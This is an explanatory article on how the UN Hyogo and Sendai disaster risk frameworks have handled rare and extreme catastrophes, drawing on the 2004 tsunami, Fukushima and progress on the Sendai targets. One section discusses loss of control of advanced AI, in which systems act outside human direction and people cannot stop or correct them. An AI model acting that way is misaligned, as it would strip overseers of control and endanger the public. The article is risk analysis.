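# How UN disaster risk frameworks have handled rare and unprecedented catastrophes, and what would carry over to advanced AI

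## What are the UN disaster risk frameworks, and what counts as a rare or unprecedented catastrophe?

The United Nations disaster risk frameworks are voluntary agreements in which governments set out how they plan to prevent disasters and limit the losses from those they cannot prevent. The two most recent are the Hyogo Framework for Action (2005–2015) and the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction (2015–2030). Both focus on disaster risk reduction, meaning policy to prevent new losses and reduce existing risk. This is distinct from emergency response, such as search and rescue or relief supplies, though governments also promise in the frameworks to prepare for that.

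The UN disaster risk frameworks deal mainly with floods, storms and earthquakes. It is much less clear what they can do about events that happen once in many centuries or have never happened, such as a catastrophe caused by advanced AI.

### Where the frameworks came from and who runs them

*How we got to now* is the official history from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR, called UNISDR until 2019). It starts in July 1979, when the UN's Disaster Relief Coordinator brought experts together to review six years of work on methods for analysing risk. A decade later, General Assembly resolution 44/236 proclaimed the International Decade for Natural Disaster Reduction, which began on 1 January 1990. According to PreventionWeb's *International Decade for Natural Disaster Reduction*, its purpose was to reduce deaths and damage from natural disasters through joint international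 action, especially in developing countries.

At first, scientists and engineers shaped the Decade's approach. In 1994 a world conference adopted the Yokohama Strategy, which gave far more weight to the social and economic conditions that make some people more vulnerable than others. In 1999 governments decided to follow the Decade with a longer-lasting International Strategy for Disaster Reduction, which also covered related technological and environmental disasters. A review of the Yokohama Strategy went to the next world conference, in Kobe in January 2005, and became the basis of the Hyogo Framework. The Sendai Framework followed in March 2015.

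Government delegations adopt these texts at a world conference, and the UN General Assembly then endorses them. It endorsed the *Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction 2015–2030* (UN General Assembly, 2015) on 3 June 2015, less than three months after the conference. Under the framework, each state has the primary responsibility for preventing and reducing risk. UNDRR supports states by reviewing progress, advising on national plans and convening a regular Global Platform where governments and others exchange information. It also runs an online monitor, to which 163 member states had contributed by early 2025, according to UNDRR (2025).

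Governments pay for their own disaster risk reduction measures, with outside support for poorer countries. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) reports that voluntary contributions make up 99.9 per cent of its own funding and came to US$49.4 million in 2025. Over 2024 and 2025 it received $107.4 million towards a work programme that needed $135 million. Switzerland, Germany and the Netherlands gave the most. Donors tied about 70 per cent of the 2025 money to particular purposes, which left $14.4 million that the office could spend as it chose, for instance on a hazard that no donor had asked it to work on.

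The UN disaster risk frameworks are not legally binding. The Council of Europe's *Information Note on Disaster Risk Reduction* (2024) classes the Sendai Framework as soft law, meaning a text that states agree to without taking on a legal duty. It has no enforcement mechanism, and as of September 2024 governments had not settled whether anything would replace it after 2030. A binding treaty on protecting people in disasters may arrive sooner. The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, finished draft articles on the subject in 2016, and one of them would oblige every state to reduce disaster risk. According to the United Nations, negotiators will meet in Manila from 25 January to 12 February 2027 to turn the draft into a treaty, with two further weeks available that August.

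### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster specialists break risk into parts. A hazard is a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. Exposure means the people, buildings, systems and other assets located where the hazard can reach them. Vulnerability means the conditions that make those people and things more likely to suffer harm. The usual shorthand is a product:

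risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

UNDRR's *Disaster risk* defines risk more loosely, as a probabilistic "function" of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity (roughly, the means people have to cope) over a specific period of time. Multiplying the first three is a simplification, but it correctly implies that risk is close to zero if any of them is. For example, a violent earthquake under an empty desert is not a disaster because there is no one there to be harmed.

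In an invented example, two cities of one million people each face a 1-in-100 chance per year of the same strong earthquake. In the first, where most buildings are brittle masonry, the shaking would kill 2 in every 100 people. In the second, where builders follow a strict code, it would kill 1 in every 10,000. The expected toll in the first city is 0.01 × 1,000,000 × 0.02, or 200 deaths a year. In the second it is 0.01 × 1,000,000 × 0.0001, or 1 death a year. Hazard and exposure are the same in both cities, but the risk differs by a factor of 200.

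Something close to this happened in 2010. In January a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck near Port-au-Prince, Haiti, and killed more than 200,000 people. In September a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck near Christchurch, New Zealand, and killed nobody. The Royal Society of New Zealand's *The Darfield Earthquake* (2010) attributes the New Zealand outcome partly to luck, because the earthquake struck at 4.35 on a Saturday morning and masonry fell into empty streets. The Haitian earthquake struck at 4.53 in the afternoon. The NZ Herald drew the same contrast but also credited the region's preparation, noting that hospitals stayed open throughout and that the city council and utilities restored most services quickly.

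The comparison is imperfect because the shaking a city feels depends on distance, depth and soil as well as magnitude, but a third case supports the same conclusion. Chile had a far stronger earthquake that February, with a tsunami, yet suffered a much more limited disaster than Haiti. Florida International University's *The 2010 Haitian earthquake aftermath* attributes the difference to very different exposure and, above all, vulnerability.

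Nobody can prevent an earthquake, so disaster policy has mostly tried to reduce exposure and vulnerability, with mixed results. By the end of the Hyogo period, exposure had grown faster than vulnerability had fallen in both richer and poorer countries, according to PreventionWeb's *Hyogo Framework for Action*.

### How large is a global catastrophe?

UNDRR's working definitions for the most extreme catastrophes come from *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a study it published with outside researchers. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Swiss think tank, paid for the study's literature review and expert survey.

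The study defines global catastrophic risks as events that could bring widespread disaster beyond the combined ability of governments and the private sector to control. Such events could kill at least 10 per cent of the world's population or alter humanity's course, but recovery remains possible. It defines existential risks as events that could directly or indirectly cause human extinction or an irreversible worldwide collapse of society.

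Stauffer and colleagues say openly that the 10 per cent figure is arbitrary. Researchers use it as shorthand for the scale they have in mind, and others draw the line elsewhere. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review that UNDRR and the International Science Council commissioned, collect the main alternatives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković drew it at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses. Kemp and colleagues (2022) proposed 25 per cent of the population together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. Set against real events, the proposals are very far apart:

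| Event or threshold | Deaths | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| All disasters, 2005–2015 (UN General Assembly) | over 700,000 | about 0.01% |
| COVID-19 (Stauffer and colleagues) | 6–20 million | about 0.08–0.25% |
| Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold | 10 million | about 0.13% |
| 1918 influenza, highest estimate (Sundaram and Mani) | 100 million | 5.4% |
| UNDRR study's threshold | about 800 million | 10% |
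| Kemp and colleagues' threshold | about 2 billion | 25% |

(The threshold and COVID-19 shares assume eight billion people; the 1918 share uses the population of the time.)

COVID-19 was probably a global catastrophe by the lowest threshold, but it fell far short of the UNDRR study's. Stauffer and colleagues say that a global catastrophe would be at least 100 times larger than COVID-19. That is right for the low estimate of COVID-19's toll, but with the high estimate, the figure is about 40 times. The total toll of a decade of ordinary disasters is less than a thousandth of the UNDRR study's threshold.

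Kemp's higher threshold, 25 per cent, was meant to separate unprecedented catastrophes from those that people have already lived through, such as the Black Death. Whether it does so depends on which estimate of the Black Death's death toll one accepts. Sundaram and Mani cite figures above half of the world's population, which would put the Black Death above both thresholds.

Some critics object to counting deaths at all. Critics of the 10 per cent definition note that it sets no time limit, so it is unclear whether a toll spread over fifty years would qualify, and that it leaves out wider social and ecological damage. The idea of a disaster beyond collective control comes from an earlier definition of biological catastrophe, which also required the disaster to be sudden. Stauffer and colleagues dropped that requirement, so a slow collapse can also count.

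### Three kinds of threat

Catastrophes differ in size and in how well people can estimate their odds from past events. Writers on catastrophe often group together threats that differ a great deal in the second respect.

Volcanic eruptions of magnitude 7 or greater are the standard example of events that are rare but recorded. The most recent was Tambora, in Indonesia, in 1815. Such an eruption throws gases high into the atmosphere, where they form aerosols that reflect sunlight, cool the planet and reduce rainfall, possibly for a decade or more. Stauffer and colleagues cite estimates that between 1 billion and 2.9 billion people would have less to eat in the aftermath. They put the chance of an eruption this large at 1 in 6 per century. If eruptions come at random, that implies a return period (the average time between events of at least a given size) of roughly 550 years. This figure is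 uncertain, but it is based on past eruptions.

Other threats have a record, though never at the scale people fear. Natural pandemics are well documented, but an engineered pandemic, caused by the accidental or deliberate release of a pathogen that people have created or modified, has no precedent at global scale. Stauffer and colleagues consider it less likely than a natural pandemic but potentially worse, because the pathogen could spread faster, kill more people and resist existing treatments and vaccines. Past outbreaks show how infection travels and when hospitals fill up, which is evidence about exposure and vulnerability, but they cannot be used to estimate how often the hazard itself would occur. Nuclear winter is similar. Two cities suffered nuclear attack in 1945, but nobody has seen soot from many burning cities block out the sun, which the UNDRR study estimates could starve up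 to 5 billion people.

Loss of control of AI means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. No catastrophe of this type, large or small, has happened, so there is no record from which to estimate a frequency. Exposure is also hard to define, because the standard definition refers to people and assets in hazard-prone areas, and a general-purpose technology has no such area. The UN's vocabulary still leaves room for loss of control, because the Hyogo definition of a hazard, which the General Assembly repeated in the Sendai text, includes human activity and "latent conditions that may represent future threats".

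People fear misuse, accidents and loss of control from advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems and their near successors. Stauffer and colleagues list deadlier pathogens, cyberwarfare, propaganda and autonomous weapons as forms of misuse. Accidents could include automated decisions worsening a military crisis that nobody wanted, or a detection system missing an outbreak. In Stauffer and colleagues' account, loss of control results from misalignment, where a system fails to follow goals that its makers conveyed imperfectly. They worried most about systems with power over infrastructure, military forces or large resources. The AI systems they used as examples in 2023 were ChatGPT, Bing Chat and DeepMind's Gato, and they wrote about more autonomous systems mainly as a future possibility. As of December 2026, that part is out of date, because the leading models work as agents,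 complete programming jobs that would take a skilled engineer a day or longer, and have solved famous open problems in mathematics. They also do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them, while the methods for aligning and monitoring them remain imperfect.

The best-known probability estimates for unprecedented hazards come from the philosopher Toby Ord, who in 2020 put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and about 1 in 6 from all causes together. The last figure matches the one for large eruptions, but researchers inferred the eruption rate from past events, while Ord's figure is his own degree of belief. Ord attaches significant uncertainties to it, and the risk researcher Seth Baum has criticised the estimates as subjective and too loosely tied to the evidence.

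Even with a good record of past eruptions, estimates of the risk can differ widely. Ord put the chance that large eruptions cause an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 10,000. Cassidy and Mani (2022) replied that the risk of a civilisation-threatening eruption was as high as 1 in 6, and argued that underestimates like Ord's steer money away from preparing for eruptions. Much of the gap arises because the two figures measure different things, since most magnitude 7 eruptions would not end civilisation. The record shows how often large eruptions happen, but how often they lead to global catastrophe is guesswork. For loss of control of AI, we would have to guess both how often it happens and how often it leads to global catastrophe.

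## How did the Hyogo Framework treat rare and extreme hazards?

The Hyogo Framework contains no special provision for rare or extreme hazards, although governments adopted it less than four weeks after the Indian Ocean tsunami of 26 December 2004. The tsunami killed more than 200,000 people and raised attendance at the Kobe conference the next month, as von Oelreich recounts in *In-depth study on the United Nations contribution to the implementation* (2011). On 22 January 2005, 168 governments at the conference adopted the framework and a declaration calling the disaster "unprecedented".

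### What governments agreed in Kobe

The framework's text is in the United Nations' *Report of the World Conference on Disaster Reduction* (2005). Governments set themselves one overall aim, a "substantial reduction of disaster losses" over the next ten years, but they attached no figure to it. They also agreed on five priorities:

1. Make disaster risk reduction a national and local priority, with institutions to carry it out.
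2. Identify, assess and monitor risks, and improve early warning.
3. Use knowledge, innovation and education to build a culture of safety.
4. Reduce the underlying risk factors.
5. Strengthen preparedness so that the response to a disaster is effective.

Most of the later criticism concerns the fourth priority, reducing underlying risk factors. These are the conditions that put people in danger before any hazard occurs, such as poverty, badly built housing, settlements on flood plains, and damaged forests or wetlands.

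The five priorities include 63 key activities, ranging from risk maps and school lessons to insurance and evacuation drills. Governments agreed to carry them out "as appropriate, to their own circumstances and capacities", which left them much freedom.

A footnote limits the framework to hazards of natural origin and "related environmental and technological hazards and risks". (The conference report mistakenly prints "national origin", but the United Nations' separately printed *Hyogo Framework for Action 2005-2015* has the right word.) Because of the word "related", a chemical spill caused by a flood or a nuclear accident caused by a tsunami is clearly within the scope. An industrial accident with no natural cause, or a software failure, appears to fall outside it. The footnote therefore covers less than the framework's own definition of a hazard.

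None of the Hyogo Framework's 63 activities distinguishes between frequent and rare events. The closest is a promise to research "emerging issues that might increase vulnerabilities and risks". Governments also agreed to develop regional plans for disasters that exceed one country's capacity to cope, which would include many extreme events, but they didn't specify what those events might be. Delegates noted in the preamble that weather and water cause the large majority of disasters, and most of the activities suit those hazards best.

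The Hyogo Framework left each government to decide how unlikely an event it should prepare for. For example, governments agreed to make hospitals, power plants and other critical facilities "adequately resilient to hazards". A power plant that can withstand the worst flood in fifty years may not withstand the worst in a thousand, and the text doesn't specify which standard is adequate.

### The Indian Ocean tsunami and the warning system that followed

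Tsunamis in the Indian Ocean were a known but rare hazard. The eruption of Krakatau in 1883 had caused one that killed tens of thousands of people. After the 2004 tsunami, geologists found layers of sand in Thailand and Aceh, in northern Sumatra, left by a wave of similar size about 600 years earlier. Countries around the Pacific had run an international tsunami warning system since the 1960s, but the Indian Ocean had none in 2004.

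The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami took roughly two hours to reach Sri Lanka and Thailand, long enough that a warning could have moved many people away from the beaches. Jan Egeland, then the UN's humanitarian chief, said in UNISDR's *Hyogo Framework for Action 2005* that good early warning systems would have meant fewer deaths.

In Kobe, governments added a special session on the tsunami to the agenda. In its closing statement they called for a warning system for the Indian Ocean and agreed that any early warning system has four elements:

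- prior knowledge of the risks that communities face
- technical monitoring and a warning service
- dissemination of understandable warnings to the people at risk
- public awareness and preparedness to act

A warning system can fail if any one of these parts is missing, but it can also partly work without the expensive ones. The Indonesian island of Simeulue, close to the 2004 earthquake, had no sirens or sensors and only about ten minutes before the waves arrived. Its people had passed down stories of a deadly tsunami in 1907, which taught them to run to the hills if a strong earthquake came and the sea drew back. Seven of the island's roughly 78,000 people died.

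In 2005, UNESCO's Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission set up a body to coordinate the new system, and warning centres in Japan and Hawaii covered the Indian Ocean in the meantime. Australia, India and Indonesia began to issue ocean-wide warnings in October 2011 and took over fully in 2013, more than eight years after the disaster. As the Kobe statement had proposed, each country kept control of its own national warnings.

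There has been no ocean-wide tsunami on the scale of 2004 since then, so nobody knows how well the system would handle one. Smaller events give some idea:

- In October 2010 an earthquake off the Mentawai islands, west of Sumatra, caused a tsunami that killed more than 400 people. Indonesia's weather agency issued a warning, but the waves arrived within minutes, before it could reach the villages.
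- In April 2012 a magnitude 8.6 earthquake struck off Sumatra. The centres issued warnings quickly and the tsunami turned out to be small. In Banda Aceh, the city that lost the most people in 2004, many residents fled by car and jammed the roads.
- In September 2018 an earthquake at Palu, on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi, set off a tsunami and caused whole neighbourhoods to sink into liquefied soil. More than 4,000 people died. The first waves came within minutes, the earthquake had cut power and communications, and Indonesia's tsunami buoys had been out of service since 2012.
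- In December 2018 part of the volcano Anak Krakatau slid into the sea and caused a tsunami that killed more than 400 people. There was no warning, because the system relied on detecting large earthquakes.

The technical half of the system now works well for coasts that a tsunami takes hours to reach. It does much less for people close to the source, whose best chance is to recognise the signs themselves, as people did on Simeulue. Engineers also built the system around earthquakes, the cause of the 2004 tsunami, which left it poorly suited to detecting the waves that a volcano caused in 2018.

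Warning systems for rare hazards are also hard to maintain, because sensors and sirens need money every year and may go unused for decades. *The Pocket GAR 2015* (UNISDR, 2015), a summary of that year's UN global assessment, reported major gaps in monitoring, particularly in low-income countries that had trouble maintaining the equipment and institutions. Local readiness to act on warnings was also very uneven.

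Even so, Hyogo-era governments did most about rare hazards in early warning. UNISDR's *Hyogo Framework for Action 2005-2015* (2011), the framework's mid-term review, cited research that found more progress on warnings for highly visible hazards such as volcanoes and tsunamis, which are often rare, than on frequent but less spectacular ones. Governments probably acted on tsunamis because they had just seen one kill people in more than a dozen countries, and they have no such experience to prompt action on a hazard that has never happened.

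### How governments scored themselves

UNISDR tracked progress through an online reporting tool called the HFA Monitor. Every two years, governments scored themselves from 1 to 5 on each of 22 indicators across the five priorities. The number of reporting governments grew from 27 in 2007 to 77 in 2009 and 136 in the 2011–2013 cycle.

The Hyogo Framework's indicators, listed in UNISDR's *Progress and Challenges in Disaster Risk Reduction* (2014), include whether a national policy and legal framework exists, whether a national platform (a standing forum of ministries, scientists, companies and charities) is functioning, and whether warning systems are in place "for all major hazards". Governments decided for themselves which hazards were major. No indicator covers rare events or the size of event that a plan could handle.

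UNISDR's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* explains the main flaw by separating inputs, outputs and outcomes. A new building code is an input, inspectors who enforce it are an output, and fewer people dying in earthquakes is the outcome. The Monitor recorded inputs, so a government could raise its score by passing the code and keep the higher score even if builders ignored it.

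This happened in practice. UNISDR's analysts went through the reports from the last two cycles and found that a common problem was plans and risk-sensitive building codes that nobody enforced. Governments lacked staff, the public did not know about the rules, or most construction took place informally. In UNISDR's mid-term data, 65 per cent of reporting countries had made local governments legally responsible for managing disaster risk, but only 20 countries reported a dedicated budget for them. (Some richer countries may not have reported one because their local governments raise their own taxes.)

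*Views from the Frontline*, a survey by a network of civil society groups, produced an average score of 2.38 in 2009, lower than the average of 2.95 in UNISDR's own global assessment that year. On the survey's scale, 2 means progress "to a very limited extent" and 3 means some activity with a lot of room for improvement. UNISDR took the gap as a sign that such scores are unreliable, because different groups judge the same work differently. That is fair, but one would also expect a gap in this direction if governments were grading their own work generously.

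By 2015 UNISDR was calling the body of progress reports "largely self-referential" and warned of "a real possibility of delusion" if people in the field mistook success in carrying out the framework for success in reducing risk. Before the Sendai conference, *The future framework for disaster risk reduction* (2014), a guide from the British development think tank ODI, recommended that the next agreement measure outcomes and let independent groups monitor progress alongside governments.

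Measuring outcomes would help less with rare hazards than with common ones. If a country's flood defences are bad, people drown within a few years and the government's score looks wrong, but a decade of reports will most likely contain no evidence of bad defences against a once-in-500-years tsunami.

### What the reviews concluded

The mid-term review, which UNISDR ran from 2010 to 2011, covered the first five years and relied mainly on interviews, workshops and governments' own reports. It found progress on laws, institutions, warning systems and preparedness. The number of national platforms rose from 38 in 2007 to 73 in February 2011, and more than 80 per cent of reporting countries had contingency plans for major disasters. Progress on the second priority was weaker, with only 46 of 83 countries reporting risk assessments that covered several hazards and could inform planning.

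The fourth priority, underlying risk, made the least progress, with only 28 per cent of countries giving themselves a 4 or 5. UNISDR was not surprised, since the causes include poverty, rapid urbanisation and climate change. It also noted that governments seemed to lower their scores as they came to understand the problem better, so some low marks may reflect more honest scoring. Planners who considered risk often did so narrowly. For a highway, they might allow for the danger to the road but ignore the people who would move to a flood plain once the road made it accessible.

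The 2015 assessment reached a similar conclusion with ten years of evidence. More than 120 countries had reformed their laws or policies since 2007, over 100 had dedicated national institutions and 85 had national platforms. UNISDR judged the framework a success in this respect. Some countries had also greatly reduced deaths, as Bangladesh did with tropical cyclones.

Most countries had treated disaster risk reduction as managing disasters through preparedness, warnings and response. UNISDR called this approach "unfit for purpose" for the underlying risks and concluded that the framework's expected outcome "has not been achieved". New risks had built up faster than governments had reduced old ones, and economic losses had reached $250 billion to $300 billion a year.

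UNISDR traced this to governments' mistaken view of disasters as outside shocks to a society that was otherwise working normally. In UNISDR's account, ordinary development creates most of the risk, for example when investors put factories on exposed coasts because land and labour there are cheap. If people think of a disaster as an outside shock, they hold nobody responsible for creating the danger.

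This argument is strong for floods and earthquakes, where losses depend heavily on where and how people build, but less complete for extreme events. UNISDR's "underlying risk" covers exposure and vulnerability well. Yet a government could reduce poverty without learning that its sea walls are too low.

### Tohoku and Fukushima

UNISDR released the mid-term review on 9 March 2011 (International Institute for Sustainable Development [IISD], 2011). The review cites Japan as a country that has made disaster risk management a national priority, and notes that each major step in Japanese disaster policy over the previous 80 years followed a major disaster: the Kanto earthquake of 1923, a typhoon in 1959 and the Kobe earthquake of 1995.

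Two days later a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off Tohoku, in north-eastern Japan. The tsunami it caused accounted for most of the roughly 18,000 people who died or went missing. Japan had sea walls, evacuation drills and probably the best tsunami warning service in the world. The Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first warning three minutes after the earthquake, but its rapid method put the magnitude at 7.9. It therefore forecast waves of 3 metres for Iwate and Fukushima prefectures and 6 metres for Miyagi, while in many places the waves were higher than 10 metres. The agency raised the forecasts about 25 minutes after the first warning, when many people had already lost power and could no longer receive updates.

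The planning had the same flaw as the forecast. Historical records describe a great earthquake and tsunami on this coast in 869, known as the Jogan event, and geologists had found the sand it left far inland. The government's disaster council had left it out of its planning scenarios because experts could not reconstruct it well enough. After the disaster, the council's expert panel admitted that this had been a mistake.

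The operator of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had several estimates of how high a tsunami might be at the site:

| Year | Basis of the estimate | Height |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Construction permit, from a wave that a 1960 earthquake in Chile had sent to a nearby port | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | Method of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | 5.7 m |
| 2008 | TEPCO trial calculation for a repeat of the Jogan event | about 9 m |
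| 2008 | TEPCO trial calculation for a large earthquake near the offshore trench | up to 15.7 m |
| 2009 | Update of the engineers' method | 6.1 m |
| 11 March 2011 | Actual tsunami | about 14–15 m |

Reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres above sea level. The highest tsunami estimate, 15.7 metres, came from applying a 2002 assessment by a government research body, which had concluded that a major tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench. TEPCO's managers doubted this and asked the Society of Civil Engineers to study it further. They did not build new defences in the meantime. TEPCO reported the estimate to the nuclear regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

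The earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the water then flooded most of its emergency generators and electrical switchgear. Without power, operators could not keep the reactors cool, and three cores melted.

The Japanese parliament's independent commission (2012) called the Fukushima accident "profoundly manmade" and concluded that TEPCO and the regulators could and should have foreseen and prevented it. It found that the regulators had been too close to the industry they oversaw. The government's own investigation committee, which also reported in 2012, recommended preparing for events that could do enormous harm even if they seem unlikely. In 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency blamed a widespread assumption in Japan that the plants were so safe that such an accident was unthinkable.

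Not everyone agrees that acting on the 2008 estimate would have prevented the accident. In June 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable for damages, partly because the real earthquake was much larger than the one in the 2002 assessment. A sea wall built to the estimate would probably not have kept the water out. One judge dissented, arguing that making the buildings watertight could have prevented the accident.

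The dissent is persuasive, because there were ways to make the plant less vulnerable without settling how high the wave would be. An air-cooled generator at reactor 6 stayed dry, and operators used it to save reactors 5 and 6. The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the earthquake and faced a tsunami of about 13 metres. Its designers had built it on ground nearly 15 metres high, and it shut down safely.

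The Hyogo Framework's scope included a tsunami striking a nuclear plant, and it listed power plants among the facilities to protect, but it gave little guidance on the decision that mattered most at Fukushima. TEPCO and the regulator needed a rule for when a disputed estimate of a rare event is strong enough to require action, and governments had not agreed on one in Kobe. Japan adopted something closer to such a rule after the disaster. Its planners now work with two levels of tsunami, building sea walls for the kind that comes every several decades to a century or so and relying on evacuation and land-use planning for the largest one that scientists consider possible.

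### Did the institutions look in the wrong direction?

Some specialists argue that the problem with the Hyogo decade was the institutions it produced. They note that policy can reduce vulnerability but not the hazard itself, yet governments spent most of their effort studying natural hazards and preparing to respond to them. Most countries also gave the work to their existing civil protection or emergency agencies, which are good at reacting quickly but have little influence over the ministries that decide where to put houses, roads and factories. The critics want a separate risk body at the highest level of government.

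In its defence, the Hyogo Framework gave many countries institutions they did not have before. The number of governments with an official contact point for the framework rose from 63 in 2006 to 192 by 2011. Regional cooperation also grew, and a legally binding disaster agreement among South-East Asian states came into force in 2009. UNISDR credited better warning and preparedness with saving lives in Bangladesh, Cuba, India and Mozambique. The Monitor may also have understated progress on underlying risk, because it often missed work done under other headings, such as social protection, water and climate policy.

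Both sides are partly right, because the institutions were a real achievement but most of them were emergency agencies under a broader name. For rare hazards, however, the critics' advice to reduce vulnerability is not enough. Lower vulnerability does protect people even when experts have misjudged the hazard, as the generator that stayed dry at Fukushima showed. But TEPCO had little reason to spend money on waterproofing while it believed that a tsunami there would never exceed 6 metres, so somebody still had to study the hazard and have the authority to act on an uncomfortable answer. The critics' premise that nobody can change the hazard itself also holds only for natural hazards. When people create the hazard, as with nuclear reactors and AI systems, they can make it smaller or choose not to create it.

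## What does the Sendai Framework cover, and what has it delivered?

The Sendai Framework covers almost every kind of disaster except war. Delegates from 187 countries adopted it on 18 March 2015 in Sendai, the largest city on the coast that the Tohoku tsunami had struck four years earlier. They kept much of the Hyogo Framework but widened the range of hazards and set targets for results as well as plans.

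### The goal, the priorities and the targets

The Sendai Framework's goal is to "prevent new and reduce existing disaster risk". Governments agreed to do this by reducing "hazard exposure and vulnerability to disaster" and by preparing better for response and recovery. They did not include reducing the hazards themselves, even man-made ones.

Hyogo's five priorities became four:

1. Understand disaster risk.
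2. Strengthen the laws and institutions that manage it.
3. Invest in disaster risk reduction.
4. Prepare for effective response, and "build back better" afterwards, meaning rebuild so that the next hazard does less harm.

The seven targets are the main novelty:

| Target | What governments promised | Baseline or deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A | Substantially lower the death rate from disasters | Average for 2020–2030 against 2005–2015 |
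| B | Substantially lower the share of people affected by disasters | Average for 2020–2030 against 2005–2015 |
| C | Reduce direct economic losses relative to world GDP | By 2030 |
| D | Substantially reduce damage to critical infrastructure and disruption of basic services, such as schools and hospitals | By 2030 |
| E | Substantially increase the number of countries with national and local risk reduction strategies | By 2020 |
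| F | Substantially increase international support for developing countries | By 2030 |
| G | Substantially increase access to early warning systems for multiple hazards, and to risk information | By 2030 |

Negotiators left blanks for percentages in the 2014 drafts, but could not agree on figures and settled for "substantially". In practice the UN uses the ten years 2005–2014 as the baseline for targets A and B.

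Targets A to D measure what disasters do to people and property, as critics of the Hyogo Monitor had asked. Targets E and G mostly measure whether strategies and warning systems exist, as the Monitor did.

### Which disasters are in scope?

The Sendai Framework, which the UN General Assembly endorsed, applies to disasters of any size, whether they are common or rare and whether they strike suddenly or build up slowly. The cause can be "natural or man-made hazards", and the framework also takes in related environmental, technological and biological dangers.

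This wording covers "man-made" as well as "natural" hazards, so a factory explosion is in scope whatever caused it. The Hyogo footnote appeared to leave out industrial accidents that had no natural cause. The new wording also adds biological hazards, so an epidemic can count as a disaster.

In 2016 a working group of government experts defined the framework's terms, and the General Assembly endorsed the definitions in February 2017. They described technological hazards as those arising from technological or industrial conditions, dangerous procedures, infrastructure failures or particular human activities. Their examples include nuclear radiation, dam failures and chemical spills, but not software. An AI system that killed people by shutting down a power grid would still fit the definition.

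The experts excluded armed conflict. Negotiators in Sendai had already argued over references to conflict and to people living under foreign occupation, and dropped them. The exclusion removes nuclear war from the framework, and with it the main route to a nuclear winter. It would also remove harm that AI-controlled weapons do in wartime. A terrorist's release of a pathogen is harder to classify, because criminal law covers the act but health authorities would have to handle the outbreak like any other.

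Leaving out conflict also weakens the framework for ordinary disasters. It covers a flood in a country at war but not the fighting that prevents people from evacuating. GNDR (2025), the civil society network behind the *Views from the Frontline* survey, asked governments at the 2025 Global Platform to do more to reduce disaster risk in conflict zones.

The Sendai Framework covers infrequent, large-scale disasters but sets out no separate procedure for them. It specifies no return period to plan for and no rule for acting on a disputed estimate like the one at Fukushima. The closest provisions list pandemics and epidemics among the drivers of risk and ask scientists to study "emerging disaster risks" over the medium and long term. A government can therefore comply fully while preparing for yearly floods but not for a giant eruption.

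### Progress on the targets

Governments reviewed the framework at its halfway point in 2023. The reviewers concluded that countries were not on track to achieve its outcome by 2030, because new risk was building up faster than governments were reducing it. UNISDR had reached the same conclusion about the Hyogo Framework in 2015. The UN's findings from the 2023 review are in a January 2023 report, which WFUNA's *WIMUN New York 2026 Study Guide* (2025) reprints, and UNDRR's *The Report of the Midterm Review* gives a fuller account.

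At the review meeting that May, governments adopted a political declaration calling for better sharing of risk data, among other things. Csaba Kőrösi, then President of the General Assembly, called the review "our last chance before 2030 to collectively change course", according to PINA's *Weak and insufficient progress made towards disaster risk reduction* (2023).

The UN's *Implementation of the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction 2015–2030* (2024), one of the Secretary-General's yearly progress reports, has figures for all seven targets:

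| Target | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| A: deaths per 100,000 people, yearly average | 1.62 (2005–2014) | 0.82 (2014–2023) |
| B: people affected per 100,000, yearly average | 1,187 (2005–2014) | 2,032 (2013–2022) |
| C: direct losses as a share of reporting countries' GDP | – | over 0.3% (2015–2023) |
| D: critical facilities damaged or destroyed each year | – | 94,428 (2015–2023) |
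| E: countries with national strategies | 57 (2015) | 129 (2023) |
| F: development aid for disaster risk reduction | – | $3.5 billion (2022) |
| G: countries with multi-hazard early warning systems | – | 108 (2023) |

The disaster death rate has halved, which is the framework's best result. Part of the fall comes from the choice of decades, because the earlier one included the 2010 Haiti earthquake and a 2008 cyclone in Myanmar that killed well over 100,000 people. The later figure also cannot include most COVID-19 deaths, because even the low estimate of six million would add nearly 8 deaths per 100,000 a year over the decade, about nine times the rate the UN reports.

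The number of people affected rose by 71 per cent instead of falling. In 2023, Kőrösi said that the known number had risen 80-fold since 2015. The two figures are hard to reconcile. The most likely explanation for the larger one is that many more countries had started to count, which may also account for some of the 71 per cent rise.

Economic losses are harder to judge. UNDRR's 2025 Global Assessment Report put direct losses at about $202 billion a year, and the full cost at more than $2.3 trillion once knock-on effects and damage to ecosystems are included. The 2015 assessment gave $250 billion to $300 billion, but it used a different method, so the difference does not show that losses fell. In its annual report for 2025, UNDRR says that losses have stabilised relative to the value of what is exposed, which would be progress if it holds. However, the research programme Integrated Research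 on Disaster Risk, or IRDR (2026), counted more than $112 billion in losses from natural hazards in the first half of 2026.

IRDR's February 2026 draft, *Accelerating the Implementation of the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction*, finds clear improvement on the targets for deaths, strategies and early warning, and limited or no progress on the other four. The 2025 edition of the UN's progress report likewise lists lower mortality, more national strategies and wider warning coverage as the main advances.

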